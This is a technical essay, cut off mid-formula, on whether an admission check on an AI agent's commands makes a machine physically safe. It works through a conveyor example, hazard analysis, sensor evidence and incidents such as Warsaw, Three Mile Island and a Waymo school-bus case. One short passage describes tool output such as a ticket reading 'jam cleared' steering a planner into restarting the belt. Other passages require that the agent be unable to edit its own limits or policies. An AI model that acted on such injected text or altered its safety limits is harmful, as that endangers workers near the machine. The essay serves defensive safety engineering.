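# From verified action preconditions to physical safety in agent-controlled machines

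## What an admission check establishes and what safety requires

An admission check is a test that software runs on a command before sending it to a machine. Engineers attach conditions to the command, and the check blocks it if those conditions do not hold according to the system's records. Industrial control has used such rules for decades. More recently, AI agents, programs that choose actions and issue the commands to carry them out, have begun sending instructions to conveyors, valves, robots and vehicles. Many of these agents use a language model that makes plans during operation, so nobody can verify the plans before the machine goes into service. Any argument that the machine is safe then depends heavily on the check.

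A passed admission check supports only part of a safety claim. It shows that the recorded conditions met the check's requirements at one moment, but an injury usually happens a little later and may involve something nobody recorded.

### A conveyor restart

In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) describe an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped because the station is waiting. A planner built on a language model decides to restart the conveyor and pick up the next part. Meanwhile an operator may have noticed a jam and reached in to clear it.

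The planner is the agent. The conveyor, its motor, the gripper, the parts on the belt and the people within reach make up the plant. Sensors turn some facts about the plant, such as whether the gripper is open, into data. A controller, an industrial computer next to the machine, drives the motor. It reads its inputs and sets its outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. The controller also stores the line's run mode, which the operator sets to PAUSED to clear a jam and back to RUN afterwards. The belt can stand still in either mode, so a person cannot tell by looking at it whether it is about to move.

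The restart command, RESUME, has two preconditions, or statements about the plant that must be true for the action to start: the line is in RUN, and the gripper is open. The controller copies its state to a central store. The admission check looks up both conditions there and admits RESUME if both entries match.

### Preconditions and what follows from them

Automated planning describes an action mainly by two lists, its preconditions and its effects. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of repair robots for a lunar base, starts from the usual definition, in which executing an action in a state that satisfies its preconditions makes its effects true and leaves every other statement unchanged. For RESUME, the preconditions are "line in RUN" and "gripper open", and the effect is "conveyor running". (In the timeline below, "the effect" instead means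 the moment at which the machine begins to act.) The last clause of the definition matters because, if nobody lists an injured hand as an effect, the restart leaves the hand unchanged in the planning model.

Such lists tend to come from the machine's command set. *SAGE* (2026), a system that checks a language model's plans against preconditions before they run in a simulator, uses about 250 lines of hand-written rules. *SAGE* describes writing rules for a new domain as a mechanical pass over the available commands, listing what each one requires to execute and what it changes. This produces the conditions under which a command works, but a command can work and still injure someone, as when a conveyor motor runs with a person's hand in the belt.

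Program logic connects the condition at the start to a claim about the end. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now usually write as {P} action {Q}: if P is true when the action starts, Q is true when it finishes. Hoare attached two reservations. The claim covers only actions that do finish, and it relies on an implementation that obeys the axioms behind the proof. Here are two such claims about the station:

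- {line in RUN, gripper open} RESUME {conveyor running}
- {line in RUN, gripper open} RESUME {nobody has been hurt}

P and the command are the same in both claims, yet an engineer could reasonably accept the first and reject the second. The admission check tests only P, so somebody has to establish beforehand whether either claim is true. Under one of Hoare's rules, if {P} action {Q} is true, it stays true when P gains further conditions. Adding unnecessary conditions to the list therefore never makes a true claim false, though it does cause the check to refuse more commands.

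Hoare's Q describes the state at the end of an action, but a person can get hurt partway through, so a safety claim needs a Q that covers every instant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds this requirement into a system for agents that make bookings and payments. Each call must come with a machine-checkable proof that the agreed constraints hold throughout the operation, in every case that the model of the operation allows.

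### The timeline

Between the facts that justify a command and the last thing the command can do to anyone lie six instants.

| Instant | At the assembly station |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The sensors and the controller report the state of the line, and the store receives a copy. |
| Decision | The planner settles on RESUME. |
| Admission | The check finds both preconditions true on the record. |
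| Release | The system sends RESUME on towards the controller. |
| Effect | The controller switches the motor on and the belt begins to move. |
| End of the consequences | The belt has stopped again, and nothing that it set in motion can still hurt anyone. |

In D'Agati and colleagues' example, the planner's inference alone takes about a second, and the proposal may then wait for a person to confirm it. Checking also takes time. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system that places safety gates in front of a robot's actions. The paper reports that each gate call took roughly 20 seconds in initial tests with the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna, and that a task required ten or more calls. That is over three minutes of checking per task, during which people and parts keep moving.

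A check may use a newer reading than the planner did, but that reading still predates the danger, which begins when the belt starts moving. After RESUME, the belt runs until something stops it, and then it may coast. The safety claim therefore covers the whole period in which the belt can do harm, while the check covers only a moment before it moves.

### From the specification to the world

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, dealt with a similar gap in the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made the argument in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave writes of that paper that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

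Their framework separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is something that people want to be true in the world. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. The third kind consists of assumptions about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Authors use different letters for these; W, for world, will do. A designer then has to defend the claim

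S, W ⊨ R

which means that R follows from S and W taken together, with no further knowledge of the world.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The requirement is that the car stops at the floor. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor, so meeting the requirement also depends on how the lift behaves (W). The sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short, which is good enough. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 12 inches, the same software still meets its specification, but the car stops almost four inches too high. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) applies the example to AI agents, treating sending the control signal as part of the specification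 and the car's safe arrival as the requirement.

S is also limited in what it may mention. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a zoo turnstile, where nobody should enter without paying. The computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism, but it receives no signal when a visitor enters. The specification therefore has to be written in terms of coins, pushes and locks, and only a fact about the turnstile (nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier) connects those to entries.

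The assembly station has the same limitation. The check can read the line's mode and the gripper's state, but it has no sensor to detect hands. A first attempt at the safety argument might run as follows.

- R: the belt never moves while anyone has a hand in it.
- S: the system never releases RESUME unless the record shows the line in RUN and the gripper open.
- W1: people reach into the conveyor only while the line is in PAUSED, and nobody sets it back to RUN until all hands are out.
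- W2: the record matches the controller's mode at the check, and the mode stays the same until the belt has started.
- W3: only a released RESUME can start the belt.
- W4: setting the line to PAUSED stops a moving belt before a hand can reach it.

Suppose the belt starts. By W3, the system has released RESUME, and by S, the record showed RUN. By W2, the line is actually in RUN as the belt starts, so by W1, no hand is in it. If someone wants to reach in later, W1 requires a pause first, and W4 ensures that the belt has stopped by the time the hand arrives. R follows. Only one step of this argument uses S, and none uses the gripper condition, which is presumably there for the next pick.

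An admission check supports S, and can do so very well. It has one of the two forms to which Jackson reduces specifications, "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur". *LEANGUARD* (2026), which screens the tool calls of AI agents, includes a theorem that every call its check allows satisfies the written policy. If the observations are faithful and every consequential call passes through the monitor, the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies. *LEANGUARD* limits the guarantee to the specification that people reviewed, so it does not cover W. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the framework to machine learning, traces many failures to W, because assumptions about the world that are incomplete, unrealistic or no longer true can leave a requirement unmet even when the specification appears correct. One such assumption in the 1993 Lufthansa accident, described in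 *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), was that an aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels.

### Five things the inference needs

A safety argument needs five things beyond a passed check to show that the operator will not be hurt. The right-hand column shows how the restart can injure someone when one of them is missing.

| Needed | What happens without it |
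|---|---|
| A complete list of conditions | Nobody listed the guard door on the far side, and the belt starts while a technician is reaching through it. |
| True readings | The operator has paused the line, but the store still shows RUN, and the belt starts under the operator's hands. |
| An adequate model of the plant | The designers assumed that parts stay put when the belt starts, but a wedged part springs loose and hits the operator. |
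| Conditions that last long enough | The line is in RUN at the check, and the operator pauses it and reaches in just before the motor starts. |
| A command carried out as approved | The check approved a slow restart, but the motor drive still has its full-speed setting, and the belt catches a sleeve before the wearer can pull away. |

Whether an accident counts as a missing condition or a bad model is partly arbitrary. Adding "no wedged parts" to the list would also have dealt with the flying part. In practice, the distinction affects how people find the fault. Reviewers who understand the plant correctly can spot a missing condition without testing the equipment, but reviewers who share the designers' mistaken model of the plant need those tests.

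Completeness is probably harder to achieve than the example of a station with one belt suggests. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car. A crash is plainly an unsafe state, but it is much harder to identify all the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one.

Huang and colleagues' system for lunar robots starts an irreversible action only after measurements have verified every precondition. One such action is pulling a module out of an energized power unit, which permanently damages the connector. They prove that the preconditions of an irreversible action are true at the moment of dispatch, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory record is. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the system carried out no hazardous action, whereas a rule that acts on unverified assumptions carried one out in 7% of trials.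 This is a real gain, especially when nobody can verify the planner. But the proof assumes that the readings are true, that nothing in the plant changes on its own between the last reading and dispatch, and that actions change only what their lists of effects mention. It also takes the list of preconditions as given and does not cover what happens after dispatch.

### Three properties that "verified" can mean

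D'Agati and colleagues distinguish three properties that people may mean when they call an action verified. Intent validity means that the conditions attached to the command, including its time limits, hold at the last check. Policy compliance means that the command carries every condition that the operator requires for that type of action. At the station, physical safety means that nobody gets hurt.

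A command can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the planner sends RESUME with only the gripper condition attached. The check passes because the gripper is open, even though the line is paused and the planner never declared the condition that mattered, the line's mode. The operator can prevent this with a policy that adds the line's mode to every RESUME, whatever the planner sends. The command then has the first two properties, but it can still injure the technician at the guard door, because the policy doesn't cover the door. A command can also be safe and fail the check. If an operator pauses the line to read a label and steps well back, a restart would not endanger them, but the check will rightly refuse it.

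D'Agati and colleagues say that their runtime, XAIR, fully provides only one of the three properties, intent validity, and does so under stated assumptions. It provides policy compliance only where an operator has installed a policy and nobody else can change it. It does not provide physical safety, so separate safety-rated equipment must still supply torque limits, collision envelopes and certified stops. A log entry reading "preconditions verified" is therefore evidence of intent validity, but a reader should check who wrote the list of preconditions before assuming policy compliance.

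## Deriving the conditions from the hazards

The two conditions on RESUME describe when the command works. To find out when it is safe, engineers have to start from the injury and work back to the commands that could cause it. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method common in aviation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure (who can command what, and what feedback they get), identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could cause a loss.

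### Four ways a command can cause harm

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Its main example is an aircraft's automatic braking unit, which can cause a hazard by failing to brake after landing, by braking during a normal takeoff, by braking too late after touchdown, or by releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. According to the handbook, these four types are provably complete. Analysts still have to think of the contexts for each type, and there is no proof that their list is complete.

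A context has to describe the actual state of the plant, as in "The planner sends RESUME while someone is reaching into the belt." The entry "The planner sends RESUME while it wrongly believes the belt is clear" is improper because it mixes the danger with one of its causes, and analysts look for causes in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. The entry about someone reaching into the belt therefore stays even if there is an emergency stop button beside the belt.

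At the assembly station, the loss is an injury to anyone. Two hazards can lead to it:

- H1: the belt moves while part of someone's body is within its reach.
- H2: a part comes off the belt and can hit someone.

Suppose the planner can send two commands, RESUME and STOP. The table gives the contexts in which each could cause a hazard.

| | RESUME | STOP |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Someone is reaching in from the front or through the far guard door (H1). A part is wedged, or the gripper still holds a part that rests on the belt (H2). The drive is set to full speed (H1, H2). | A tall part is standing loose on the belt and topples off (H2). |
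| Withheld | No hazard found. | Someone is reaching towards the moving belt (H1). |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator has ended the pause, but a colleague is still inside the guards (H1). | The belt stops only after the hand has reached it (H1). |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | Does not apply. | Does not apply. |

The last row is empty because both commands are single signals with no duration. The table lists a belt that runs too long as a late STOP. The entry for a withheld RESUME depends on the station. On a line that carries parts through an oven, for example, a stationary belt could start a fire. Tracing each entry to a hazard also shows that the gripper condition matters for safety as well as for the next pick, because a part may fly loose if the belt starts while the gripper is holding it down.

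Only some of these entries can become preconditions. An admission check runs only when a command arrives, so it can do nothing about a STOP that nobody sent. Other equipment, such as a controller that cuts the motor whenever the line goes to PAUSED, has to cover that case.

### The list for RESUME

Leveson and Thomas invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint, such as "the planner must not send RESUME while someone is reaching in." The check cannot test this constraint yet because the station has no sensor for hands. Designers have to replace it with facts that a sensor can report, which sometimes means buying the sensor. They could install a light curtain at the front, a row of beams that a hand interrupts, and fit a switch to the guard door at the back. Neither device detects a person who has stepped inside and shut the door, so after every pause or door opening, someone must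 also look in and then press a reset button outside the guards.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a more mechanical way to reach such conditions. Analysts choose the variables that matter, write out every combination of their values, and judge whether the command would be hazardous in each. For opening a train's doors, the variables are the train's motion (stopped or moving) and its location (at a platform or not aligned), which makes four combinations. The station has seven yes-or-no variables and therefore 2⁷ = 128 combinations. RESUME is acceptable in only one of them, which gives this list:

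| Condition | Situation it rules out |
|---|---|
| `line.state == 'RUN'` | The operator has paused the line and may be about to reach in. |
| `curtain.front == 'CLEAR'` | A hand is in the belt at the front. |
| `door.far == 'CLOSED'` | A technician is reaching through the far guard door. |
| `guard.reset == true` | Someone is still inside the guards after a pause or a door opening. |
| `belt.jam == false` | A wedged part springs loose when the belt pulls at it. |
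| `gripper.state == 'OPEN'` | The gripper holds a part down while the belt moves. |
| `drive.speed_limit <= 0.1` | The belt starts at more than 0.1 metres per second. |

The notation follows D'Agati and colleagues, whose prototype accepts only comparisons between a named value and a constant, joined by "and". It can't express conditions about stretches of time, so the controller has to work out whether anyone has pressed the reset button since the door was last opened, and publish the answer as a single value. It also has no "or", so if engineers find a second acceptable combination of conditions, they need a separate command with its own list. For example, a technician may need to creep the belt forward with the door open while holding down an enabling switch, which would require a command such as JOG.

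### The qualification problem

Most readers could add to this list, which omits, for example, a hose that a cleaner has left across the belt and a visitor's scarf. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this difficulty the qualification problem. His example is the rule that a boat can carry people across a river. The rule needs exceptions for a leak and for missing oars, and a critic can always demand another for an event "that no-one has previously thought of". McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, adds that a rule with enough qualifications becomes almost impossible to apply.

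Logic can supply some of the missing conditions. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses ways to derive hidden preconditions from constraints on the state of the world. For example, if two objects can never occupy the same place, a program can derive that the gripper may put a part down only where there is free space. But it cannot derive a condition about hoses unless someone gives it a fact about them.

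McCarthy was concerned with actions that fail, but harmful actions are harder to deal with. A traveller who finds no oars in the boat learns about the missing condition at once and can try something else, while a missing safety condition can stay hidden for years because most restarts happen when nothing is lying on the belt.

### Defaults, fences and physical limits

McCarthy's own reply is a default assumption. A program assumes that an action works unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. In his example of a world made of blocks, the general rule is

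if nothing prevents move(x, y) in situation s, then x is on y in the situation that results.

Separate rules list the obstacles, such as another block on top of x. A programmer can add an obstacle without rewriting the general rule, and a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

An admission check with a finite list already works like this when people treat a pass as proof of safety, because they are assuming that no danger exists beyond the listed ones. McCarthy warns that such a conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and he calls the method a rule of conjecture when people use it in real life. A conjecture is good enough for a planner that can replan after a failure, but it is weak grounds for starting a machine next to people. Probabilities don't obviously help either. McCarthy objects that people usually haven't set up the range of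 possibilities to which the probabilities would apply. An engineer can measure how often a door switch fails, but not the failure rate of something nobody has thought of.

Engineers can also restrict the machine's operating domain, the circumstances in which it may run. They might allow only trained staff and parts under two kilograms, and forbid cleaning unless the power is locked off. McCarthy thought it would be "cheating" to solve his river puzzle by declaring that nothing can go wrong with the boat. Engineers, however, can act to make their assumptions true, for example by building a fence rather than just declaring that nobody is there. But every restriction becomes an assumption about the world that somebody has to keep true. If the rule is that nobody may use a hose, somebody has to make sure the cleaner knows it.

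Limiting a machine's speed and force doesn't require a list of the ways an accident could happen. A part of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries an energy of ½*mv*². For a two-kilogram part, that is 0.25 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 0.01 joules at 0.1 metres per second, so cutting the speed to a fifth cuts the energy to a twenty-fifth. A torque limit on the motor similarly caps the force with which the belt can pull at a hand, however the hand got there. This is probably the strongest of the three replies for an agent that keeps producing new plans. However, a wedged part can store energy like a spring and release far more than the formula gives for the belt's speed, and a hot or sharp part can injure someone at any speed. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. The last condition on the list only checks a setting, whereas a limit built into the drive holds even if the setting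 is wrong.

### Who writes the conditions

The agent, the operator and the equipment maker have different information. The agent has access to its plan's assumptions, such as the next part's type, and can attach an assumption to a single command. The operator knows the site, including the far door and the habits of the people who use it. The maker knows how far the belt coasts and where it can trap a finger, but may never have seen the building.

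D'Agati and colleagues tested RESUME commands that lacked the line-state condition, and paused the line before their runtime, XAIR, decided whether to release each command. XAIR released all of them. Once the operator's policy made the condition mandatory, XAIR blocked all of these commands. When the agent declared the condition, XAIR refused all 100 commands that followed a pause and released all 100 valid ones. These results follow from the design and do not show how often a real planner would forget a condition. They are still a good reason not to base a safety claim on a list of conditions that the agent wrote.

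The operator can add the maker's conditions to the same policy, and the agent cannot remove them. However, anyone who can edit the policy can delete a condition, so the prototype can require an operator's token for changes. Each condition also applies to only one type of command. If the operator writes conditions for RESUME but forgets JOG, the planner can move the belt with JOG, subject only to the conditions it declared itself. Starting from the hazard helps prevent this omission, because H1 concerns a moving belt and so directs the analyst to every command that can move it.

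Language models can also help write the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool built on a language model and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved. An operator who takes conditions from such a tool has to include the tool in the safety argument.

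What the agent reads deserves the same attention. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to find hazards in agents' tool use, and notes that a tool's output often enters the model's context and can influence all its later reasoning. At the station, a maintenance ticket with the words "jam cleared" could prompt the planner to send RESUME. The paper proposes information flow control, which restricts where data may travel and what it may affect. For RESUME, a simple precaution is to make the conditions depend only on values the planner cannot write.

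### What policy authors have to justify

He and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Admission Control*, describe in more detail what the writer of such a policy must specify. Their system guards agents that change computing infrastructure. In the main example, an agent promotes a standby database to replace the primary one. The policy assigns obligations to each action according to its type and risk. Each obligation specifies a condition and the evidence that counts towards it. The system classifies each obligation as satisfied, violated or unknown, and requests the missing evidence for any that are unknown.

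Every required obligation must be satisfied separately. An example from He and Yu shows why a total score would be dangerous. Suppose a rule admits an action when x + y ≥ 1, but safety requires x ≥ 1. With x = 0 and y = 5, the rule admits the action even though the safety condition fails. At the station, a scoring rule could admit an action while a hand is in the belt because the doors are closed and the drive is slow.

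He and Yu then divide the safety argument into two implications:

- Evidence soundness: if the system admits an action, the conditions in the policy really hold.
- Policy adequacy: if those conditions hold, the action is safe according to the model of the environment.

A policy must be adequate for every action and every state, and the policy author must show that it is. He and Yu require the author to connect each obligation to something that must remain true in the domain, and to justify the conditions that the system rechecks just before dispatch. An author at the station would have to explain how a closed far door helps keep bodies away from a moving belt. He and Yu acknowledge that their system cannot infer a complete safety specification from an instruction in ordinary language, but that acknowledgement does not cover obligations missing from the policy. If a policy omits the requirement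 to cut off the old primary database, a cryptographic hash of the exact request does not make the omission safe.

Their experiments test enforcement. In 390 trials across 13 simulated scenarios, the system completed 120 safe database promotions and no harmful ones, while a check of permissions alone allowed 180 harmful ones. But the simulated databases contain only a small set of known preconditions, so this result provides little evidence about conditions that an author might overlook. The system also refused 30 safe promotions because the evidence for them was unavailable.

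### Refusing a start and refusing a stop

Such refusals are usually acceptable for a start command. If the check refuses RESUME because it cannot reach the store, the belt stays still and the station loses some production. But refusing STOP for the same reason leaves the belt running, perhaps towards someone's hand.

D'Agati and colleagues therefore have the operator sort command types into classes. XAIR authorizes a command in the stop class as long as the message is well formed. It logs any preconditions the agent attached without evaluating them, and the operator cannot make any of them mandatory. A stop also blocks earlier commands to the same machine that are still waiting for their last check. With this rule off, XAIR released RESUME after the stop in 238 of 330 trials in one of its two release modes; with the rule on, it never did. Emergency stops take a separate path through safety-rated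 equipment.

The agent cannot influence the classification, since a RESUME labelled as a stop would bypass the check. Operators can still make mistakes, and if they forget to classify a stop, XAIR can refuse it like any other command.

A command's name doesn't reliably indicate its class, because commands that stop something can also cause harm. Leveson and Thomas list braking during a normal takeoff as an unsafe control action, and cutting the power to a magnet that holds up a load can injure someone. Engineers should instead classify a command by the state the plant would be in if the command were refused. Refusing when in doubt is right if that state is safe, and wrong if people are in danger until the command goes through. Sometimes accepting and refusing both carry a risk, as with the tall part that topples when the belt stops. Gentler braking or side rails would be a better remedy there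 than a precondition on STOP.

### Near misses that pass every check

The system reports no error when the list of conditions is incomplete. Suppose the cleaner's hose is lying across the belt when the planner sends RESUME. All seven conditions are true, so the system admits the restart and logs it as an ordinary one. The belt then drags the hose past the cleaner's face, and the cleaner hits the emergency stop.

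D'Agati and colleagues use "near miss" differently, to mean a command that passes its first validation but fails the recheck before release. In those cases, the check caught the problem. To find missing conditions, investigators need to examine the commands that the check let through, using records from outside the check. They can look for emergency stops, light curtain trips and motor overloads within a few seconds of an admitted start, and ask the staff what happened. The machine's reply to the command is not enough, because a harmful action can still return a success message. This is partly why He and Yu built their tests around an independent observer.

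For each event, investigators should establish whether the listed conditions were true when the belt began to move. If one was false, either a reading was wrong or the state changed after the check. If all were true, the list lacks a condition or the designers misunderstood the plant.

The hose then goes into the table of unsafe control actions as a new context for RESUME. It may not lead to an eighth condition, because the station has no sensor for hoses, and locking off the power during cleaning may work better. When a condition can be tested, He and Yu allow it to be proposed from an incident analysis but require approval before it enters the active policy. Adding a condition may invalidate approvals the system has already issued, and a RESUME still waiting for release would then need a new check against the longer list.

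## Getting evidence that the conditions hold

The check on RESUME compares seven stored values with seven constants. It passes when they match, whether or not the stored values describe the station correctly. If the store shows the far door as closed while a technician is holding it open, the system releases the command, logs a pass and raises no alarm.

Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calls this a silent failure. In Or's definition, a silent failure occurs when

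the system authorizes the action, and (M = 0 or V = 0).

M is 1 if the action is acceptable in the true state of the world, and V is 1 if the evidence is good enough to act on. Because of V, a restart based on a dead door sensor counts as a silent failure even if the door happened to be closed. Counting only injuries misses such cases, which may be much more common.

False values get into a store by different routes, and a remedy for one route often does nothing for another.

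### A true reading that stands for something else

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. An A320 slows on the runway using ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until sensors gave evidence of a landing. The spoilers unlocked only if both main landing gears carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both turned faster than 72 knots. The reversers unlocked only if the shock absorbers on both gears were compressed.

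The aircraft came in about 20 knots fast and leaning to the right. Its right gear touched the runway 770 metres from the threshold, but the left gear didn't touch down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In those nine seconds the aircraft covered more than a quarter of the 2,800-metre runway without spoilers or reversers, and the crew had no way to override the lock. It left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

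The speed and the water on the runway contributed to the accident, but the sensors worked, and the left shock absorber really was uncompressed. No sensor directly measures whether the aircraft has landed and needs to slow down, so the designers used the shock absorbers and wheels as a proxy, which works in an ordinary landing.

At Warsaw, this mistake made the logic refuse an action that the crew needed. The same kind of mistake can also make a check pass when it should fail. For example, the station's light curtain correctly reads CLEAR when its beams are unbroken, even if someone has stepped past them and is standing next to the belt.

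### A command mistaken for a measurement

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, so the staff didn't know the reactor was losing cooling water through it.

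One of these indicators was a lamp that lit up when the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that opens it, had power. When the control system cut the power, the lamp went out and the operators concluded that the valve had shut, but the lamp showed the command, not the valve's position. The plant had installed the lamp after the valve stuck open once before, during startup testing, even though it couldn't detect that failure. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the root causes, and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

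Programmers can easily repeat this mistake. A controller can command the gripper to open and write OPEN to the store in the same cycle, before the jaws have moved, so the entry is false if a jaw sticks.

Huang and colleagues avoid this in their lunar robot by never accepting a controller's completion flag as evidence. To confirm that the robot has picked something up, their software checks the angle of the jaws, whether the lift was at least five centimetres, and the motion in the camera image. After the robot presses a button, its joint positions show that the finger travelled far enough, but telemetry or a camera must confirm the effect on the equipment.

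### A forged reading

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It recorded sensor values while the centrifuges were running normally and replayed them during the attack, so the monitoring systems showed normal operation. Plausibility checks do little against a replay because the values are genuine readings from an earlier time.

Digital signatures offer some protection. A sensor computes a signature from its message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't been changed since. Malware that handles the message after it leaves the sensor then can't forge a reading. It can still replay an old signed message, so each message also needs a counter, or a random number that the check has just sent to the sensor. If the controller signs for its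 sensors, however, malware on the controller can get a valid signature for any false reading.

A signature proves where a reading came from, but the reading can still be false. If a technician tapes a magnet beside the switch on the far door to be able to work with the door open, the switch will report CLOSED with a valid signature. The lamp signal at Three Mile Island would have misled the operators just as badly if it had been signed.

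### A wrong answer from a person

Some systems ask a person when their own sensors cannot settle a question. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which the person answered incorrectly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

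The car had stopped before it asked, so it already had evidence that it should wait, and the answer overrode that evidence. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects statements from seven companies. All of them said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions from remote staff. The senator's office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt and asks whether the remote agent was looking at outdated information. Waymo puts the average one-way delay to its US staff at 150 milliseconds. That delay would hardly explain the answer if the stop arms were out the whole time the car stood there.

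The wording of the question may have made matters worse. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals in the picture. Two separate questions, each allowing "can't tell", would have given the car more information. A designer can also treat an answer that contradicts the sensors as unresolved, so that the car keeps waiting, although this would sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily.

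Waymo cars have also passed school buses for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a software fault in which cars that had stopped for a bus set off again because the software wrongly classified them as being in the way. Better evidence about the lights would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the software used the evidence. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate and said that most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). For each incident, investigators need to find out whether the software had incorrect information about the bus or used correct information wrongly.

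The assembly station also relies on a human answer. Whoever presses the reset button outside the guards is in effect stating that someone has looked inside and found nobody there.

### What the station's seven values show

An engineer can go through a list of conditions and ask what each signal measures directly. The answers depend on the equipment. Suppose the station uses common, inexpensive signals:

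| Condition | What the signal shows directly | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| `line.state == 'RUN'` | The store's copy of the controller's mode | The operator has changed the mode since the last copy. |
| `curtain.front == 'CLEAR'` | Nothing is interrupting the beams | Someone has already stepped past them. |
| `door.far == 'CLOSED'` | A magnet is next to the switch | Someone has taped a spare magnet there. |
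| `guard.reset == true` | Someone pressed the button after the last pause or door opening | They pressed it without looking in. |
| `belt.jam == false` | The motor drew a normal current when the belt last ran | A part has become wedged since then. |
| `gripper.state == 'OPEN'` | The controller sent the command to open | A jaw has stuck. |
| `drive.speed_limit <= 0.1` | The limit in the controller's settings | The drive is using a different limit. |

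If the controller infers jams from the motor current, the jam signal gives no information while the belt is stopped, which is when the check uses it. A sensor that detects the parts directly would be better.

### A second sensor

The usual remedy for an unreliable sensor is to add another. If a door switch wrongly reports CLOSED in one reading out of 100, and a second switch has the same error rate but fails independently, both are wrong in only one reading out of 10,000.

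But switches on the same door are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each switch's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a bent door frame. Both switches are then wrong together in about one in 1,000 readings (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). That is ten times the rate for independent failures, and a third switch of the same type would hardly reduce it.

Engineers therefore like to combine sensors that work on different principles, but these can still share a cause of failure. At Warsaw, the spoiler logic accepted either load or wheel speed, but a left gear that wasn't pressing on the runway could neither compress its shock absorber nor spin up its wheels. At Three Mile Island, the staff had other instruments too, but some of these gave inadequate or misleading information, according to the NRC. At the station, steam from cleaning could blind both a light curtain and a camera.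 Using two good sensors also doesn't protect against malware in a store that both report through.

The rule for combining the sensors depends on the command. RESUME should require both sensors to show a clear belt, so a false alarm from either one will block a restart. Either sensor detecting a hand should be enough to trigger a stop.

### Error margins

When a check depends on a measured quantity such as speed or distance, designers can set its threshold to allow for measurement error. Suppose the true value x must not exceed a limit L, and the reading r is never off by more than ε. If the check requires r ≤ L − ε, then x ≤ r + ε ≤ L, so the true value is within the limit whenever the check passes. For example, if the limit is 0.1 metres per second and the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.01 metres per second, the measured speed may be at most 0.09 metres per second.

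Or applies this to a warehouse robot that may move only if it can stop before it hits something. The distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/2a + margin,

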